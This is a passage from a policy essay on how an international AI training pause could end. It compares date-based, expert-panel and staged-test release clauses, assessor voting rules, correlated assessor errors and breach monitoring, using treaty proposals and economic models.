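The jump that Barnett feared at the end of a pause could come from stockpiled chips as well as cheaper ones. If companies would otherwise have made their largest training runs four times bigger every year, and they kept buying chips during a two-year pause, they could start a run 16 times the old size as soon as the pause ended. They would have a reason to keep buying, because the chips they use to serve customers can also train models. If the pause reduced their revenue or made investors doubt that large runs would resume, companies would buy fewer chips and the jump would be smaller.

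Even if the jump only brought AI to the level it would have reached without a pause, moving through several levels of capability in a few weeks would leave little time to notice problems at each one. Safety researchers would have had two extra years to work, but whether that makes up for the faster progress afterwards depends on how much they can learn without access to the larger models.

Developers might make up nearly all the time lost to a delay. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate somewhat understates the effect. annawang would let training continue during the waiting period and restrict only the use of the new model, because better algorithms would otherwise accumulate while training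 was stopped.

Raising the cap in steps would hold back the stored chips but not the stored algorithms. The assessor could test new methods on small models before each step and make the increase smaller if the methods had improved faster than expected. But developers would have to disclose those methods, and a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle until the next step would have a strong reason to keep its best ones secret.

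## How the properties conflict and how to choose among them

In March 2026 Dean Ball asked people who want the United States and China to agree on a pause what metric would end it, who would decide whether the countries had met that metric, and what would happen if only one country thought they had (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, 2026). These questions are hard to answer together because a metric that both countries can check is usually a poor measure of the danger, and a better measure needs a judge whom both will trust.

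### Finke's ranking

Finke wants a condition for relaxing an AI treaty to have four properties: accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty, and precedent. Preserving sovereignty means that governments keep a plausible way out if their view of AI changes. Precedent matters because governments have more confidence in arrangements that have worked in other treaties.

On this list, verifiability covers specificity, since Finke counts unambiguous wording as part of it. Accuracy covers resistance to gaming, since Finke wants a condition to track the danger even when people try to manipulate it. Stability, attainability and the default are not graded, though Finke notes that governments may never create a global AI project, and that any country whose membership the treaty required could hold up release by staying out. Sovereignty and precedent mostly affect whether governments would sign,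 not whether the pause would end at the right time.

The table gives Finke's grades for seven types of condition. "Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. The last two columns contain scores that are not Finke's, calculated by counting high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. One column weights the properties 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order of importance, which is the order the table lists them in, and the other weights them equally.

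| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | Score, Finke's order | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium | 19 | 8 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High | 19 | 9 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | 17 | 7 |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | 21 | 8 |
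| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low | 18 | 7 |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 | 8 |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium | – | – |

Progress in preparedness comes first when the properties are ranked in Finke's order, but a fixed time limit comes first when they are weighted equally. The margins are small and the grades are judgements, so changing a single grade could alter the result. The choice therefore depends at least as much on how the properties are ranked as on the grades.

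Finke bases the ranking on the assumptions that the signatories are the NATO countries and China, that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. Governments that are very afraid will put up with intrusive inspections and untried arrangements, so accuracy matters more to them than the other three properties. Governments that expect large benefits from AI also have more reason to value accuracy, because they gain more by ending the pause as soon as it is safe.

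Finke defends the assumption about fear by arguing that only governments that shared that fear would be willing to negotiate. But a government might also negotiate because it is behind and wants to slow the leader down. Such a government would probably care more about verifying the leader's compliance than about ending the pause at the right moment.

Finke recommends a treaty that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they failed to, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years, or terminate it. A party could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances, after giving notice.

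Finke's proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which countries committed to research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. The organisation could then see how the limits affect safety research before writing those conditions.

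One weakness of this plan is that it leaves the conditions to be specified later, an option that Finke can't grade for accuracy because nobody knows what the organisation would propose. Another is that it favours any party that wants the pause to end. That party could reject the proposed conditions and refuse the extension, and the treaty would lapse as it would under a fixed time limit. Finke suggests that the agreement of a subset of signatories might be enough. That would stop a small country from blocking the conditions, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let others outvote it. Making the two-year extension automatic would at least remove the incentive to block agreement at the five-year mark.

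### Where improving one property weakens another

Accuracy conflicts with verifiability because the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, and inspectors can measure only what exists. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 paper from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a rule that would require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research. Auditors could check those shares, but fixed shares slow development mostly at lower levels of capability. Extra time is worth more later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety work.

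The group considers it ideal for outside assessors with the same access as employees to estimate the risk that each company creates. The government might then require less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. This measures the danger much more directly. However, the group expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates, and warns that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. An auditor who takes a bribe to misreport compute is easier to catch, because someone else can recount the compute.

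The same proposal partly avoids this conflict. Auditors can't easily distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable, so the AI Futures Project would have companies publish the code and results of all the work they do with their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised other research as safety work would be giving that research to its competitors. Auditors could then mainly check that the company had published everything. This loses some accuracy, because companies would keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, so the findings might not apply to their real systems.

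**Specificity conflicts with resistance to gaming** because a developer that knows exactly which tests its system must pass can prepare for only those. Drawing the tests at random partly solves this. Suppose a treaty lists 200 tests, each for a different fault, and the assessor picks 20 of them after the developer has handed over its system. A developer that had fixed only 150 of the faults would have about a 0.2% chance of passing all 20 tests. The condition would still be specific, because the treaty would state in advance how the assessor chooses the tests and what counts as a pass. But the tests would miss any fault not on the list, and maintaining a large pool of good tests costs more than maintaining a short list.

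Stability conflicts with learning, since if nobody can change a condition, nobody can correct the mistakes in it. Two papers by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo suggest a fixed rule for changing a limit instead of a fixed limit. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they show that a regulator who doesn't know what companies have learned should set firm limits that tighten or loosen as its own beliefs change. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that only limits of this kind work whatever the company learns and give the regulator no reason to abandon them later.

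An AI treaty could apply this by stating in advance how much the cap would rise or fall after each possible test result. The parties could then adjust the cap as they learned more, without renegotiating. The regulator in the mathematical model acts on its true beliefs, but a real regulator that wanted to end the pause could report whatever belief produced the higher cap. The treaty would therefore have to tie the cap to results that others could check.

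*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models the conflict between strictness and attainability fairly exactly. In the model, a government promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed about 5% a month and that no AI milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. In the main example, the most advanced system would be 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If all compute went into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take about 17 months. Development would have taken 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30.

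If safety research were only 40% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take 43 months and the government would have to break one of its promises. Keeping both promises requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity. Gan shows that a developer could keep both above 69% by spending a year on safety alone before resuming, but doesn't settle whether both can be kept between 57% and 69%.

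A release condition based on risk sets the acceptable level of danger but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. In Gan's simulations, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as expected, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk. A fixed schedule makes the delay predictable, but the danger when the pause ends could be higher or lower than expected. Drafters therefore have to decide whether limiting the danger or keeping to a schedule matters more before they know whether they can do both.

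### How many assessors should have to agree

Independence conflicts with expertise because many of the best-qualified assessors have worked for developers. Suppose an insider wrongly clears 10% of unsafe systems, a less knowledgeable outsider wrongly clears 20%, and an insider captured by a developer would clear everything. The outsider then stops more unsafe systems if the chance that the insider has been captured exceeds 11%. Auditors' behaviour in the Gujarat experiment suggests that good rules for paying and assigning assessors can lower that chance.

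A treaty could also use several assessors with different backgrounds, but it would then have to say how many must agree. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the simplest version, with two reviewers, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to committees of any size. If each of *n* members independently approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them approve is

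> *h* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*.

Suppose each assessor wrongly clears 10% of unsafe AI systems and wrongly refuses 30% of safe ones. For the last column, suppose also that a system has a 20% chance of being safe before anyone assesses it.

| Who must agree | Unsafe systems cleared | Safe systems cleared | Chance that a cleared system is safe |
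|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27% | 97% | 47% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 78% | 88% |
| All three | 0.1% | 34% | 99% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 53% | 99.7% |

Requiring all three assessors to clear a system almost eliminates false clearances, but it also holds back two-thirds of the safe systems. The best choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Under the release rule given earlier, requiring two of three clearances is the best three-assessor rule if a false release is between about 0.2 and 4 times as bad as waiting. Requiring all three is best if it is between about 4 and 86 times as bad. Above that, even three clearances would not justify release.

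Requiring four of five assessors to agree does better on both counts than requiring all three of three, because two extra opinions help more than giving every assessor a veto. It also prevents a single captured or stubborn assessor from keeping the pause in place. However, it is hard to find five competent assessors whose mistakes are independent.

### When assessors make the same mistake

Suppose that in a fifth of cases, all the assessors rely on the same test results and therefore reach the same verdict. In those cases, three assessors are no better than one. Across all cases, requiring unanimity then clears 2.1% of unsafe systems instead of 0.1%, and the chance that a unanimously cleared system is safe drops from 99% to 83%. A two-of-three rule is affected less, with false clearances rising from 2.8% to 4.2%. Hiring more assessors hardly helps, because the shared verdicts alone clear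 2% of unsafe systems regardless of how many assessors there are.

Assessors will probably use AI to help them read records and grade tests, and there is good evidence that AI models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend. Giving assessors better AI tools could therefore make each assessor more accurate but make them less independent of one another.

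Using a different kind of tool may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for making decisions. These studies show that buying tools from different companies is not enough to make the assessments independent. However, they concern exam questions, essays and similar material, so they don't show how often assessors would make the same mistake about a dangerous system.

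Looking for disagreements won't reveal this problem because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that share a consistent error never contradict each other. One check is to give every assessor some systems with planted faults and count how often they all miss the same one. The treaty could also require different kinds of evidence, so that one team attacks the system, another studies its internal workings, and a third examines how the developer trained it. A mistake in one of these methods is less likely to mislead the others.

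### Three clauses for one cap

Suppose two rival governments and their allies agree in January 2027 to cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. They could end the cap in at least three ways. The simplest is a date:

> No party shall permit a training run above 10²⁴ operations before 1 January 2032.

They could instead rely on an expert panel:

> No party shall permit a training run above 10²⁴ operations until four of the Panel's five members find that runs of up to 10²⁵ would carry less than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

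Or they could use staged tests and a review date:

> (a) The cap is 10²⁴ operations. It rises tenfold when four of the five assessors find that models trained at the current cap have passed tests drawn at random from the Annex, and that the assessors' published predictions about those models were accurate within the Annex's margin.
>
> (b) Each increase lapses after 18 months unless four assessors confirm it.
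>
> (c) The parties shall review this article on 1 January 2032. It continues unless they agree to change it.

| Property | Date | Expert panel | Staged tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Poor, since the date arrives whether or not AI is safe | As good as the panel's judgement | Good if danger grows gradually, poor if it appears suddenly |
| Specificity | Complete | Low, since members must interpret "catastrophe" and estimate its probability | High, though assessors must still judge some results |
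| Verifiability | Anyone can check | Anyone can count the votes, but few can check the reasons | Other teams can repeat the tests, but can't confirm safety directly |
| Resistance to capture | No assessor to capture, but a clear target for lobbying | Weak, with five people to persuade and no fixed evidence | Better, though developers still supply the models |
| Stability | High on paper, with growing pressure as the date approaches | The wording is stable, but the panel's standards can drift | The parties must keep updating the tests |
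| Attainability | Certain | Doubtful, because 0.1% may be impossible to demonstrate | Each step is attainable if the tests are |
| Default | The cap ends | The cap stays | The cap stays, and unconfirmed increases lapse |

The staged clause avoids the worst failing of each alternative, but it is the most complicated and needs assessors who can keep up. Drafters can easily weaken such a clause. A proposed U.S. framework, for example, would require a government centre to test AI models before release but let developers go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the requirement would therefore bind only as far as the centre's capacity allowed. Under the staged clause, the cap instead stays in place longer if assessors are late, which is safer but gives developers reason to complain.

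*Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty deals with that complaint by letting governments appeal excessive delays, without limiting how often the agency overseeing training runs can extend its deadline. The agency could also obtain saved versions of a model during training and halt the run if they showed worrying capabilities. Adding those powers to the staged clause would let assessors stop a dangerous run before it finished.

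### What would favour each clause

A fixed date makes most sense if people are confident that researchers will have dealt with the danger by then, or if a mistake would not do much harm. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will be safe by 2032, and that the panel has the error rates in the earlier example and shares a fifth of its verdicts, so that it clears 2% of unsafe systems and 56% of safe ones. The date is then better only if a false release is less than about 0.45 times as bad as waiting for the panel's next decision. If the chance of safety by 2032 is 95%, that threshold rises to about 8.5 times. Most people who want a pause think a false release would be far worse than that.

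If the governments couldn't agree on an auditor, they might still accept a date for lifting the pause as a stopgap, since a date doesn't require an auditor to declare AI safe. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than the U.S. government would have choosing its own.

The panel clause suits people who think that the danger is severe, that tests on weaker systems will miss it, and that waiting does little harm by comparison. Experts can at least consider theory as well as test results. But the governments must trust the panel. They could appoint two American members, two Chinese members and one from elsewhere. Since release requires four votes, either pair could block it. That would reassure both governments, but it would also let either prolong the cap for reasons unrelated to safety.

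The staged clause works best if danger grows gradually and gives warning, and if delay is harmful enough that people want some of the benefits of larger models before anyone can show that all of them are safe. It relies more on inspectors' ability to catch cheating than on the other side's honesty. *AI Breakout Time* proposes setting the cap low enough that a country that broke the agreement would need a long time to reach dangerous capabilities, as negotiators tried to do with uranium in the Iran deal. If inspectors needed six months to discover a breach and governments needed two to respond, the treaty could forbid raising the cap to a level that would let a violator reach those capabilities in less than eight months. Better algorithms would shorten the time a violator needed, so the cap might have to fall even if everyone had complied.

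*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop advancing AI while their stocks of compute keep growing. At first, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years of added compute it would need less than six. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so deterring a breach takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than cooperation is worth. In the main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

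Gan's values for how much the countries want each outcome are illustrative. In the same example, a country that cheated would overtake the paused leader but still reach the most advanced AI after the leader did, so the 19 months matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If it is, a cap that began in January 2027 would be at risk of failing by August 2028, more than three years before the date in the fixed clause or the review in the staged one. The parties would then need to hold an earlier review, make monitoring cheaper or limit purchases of new chips.
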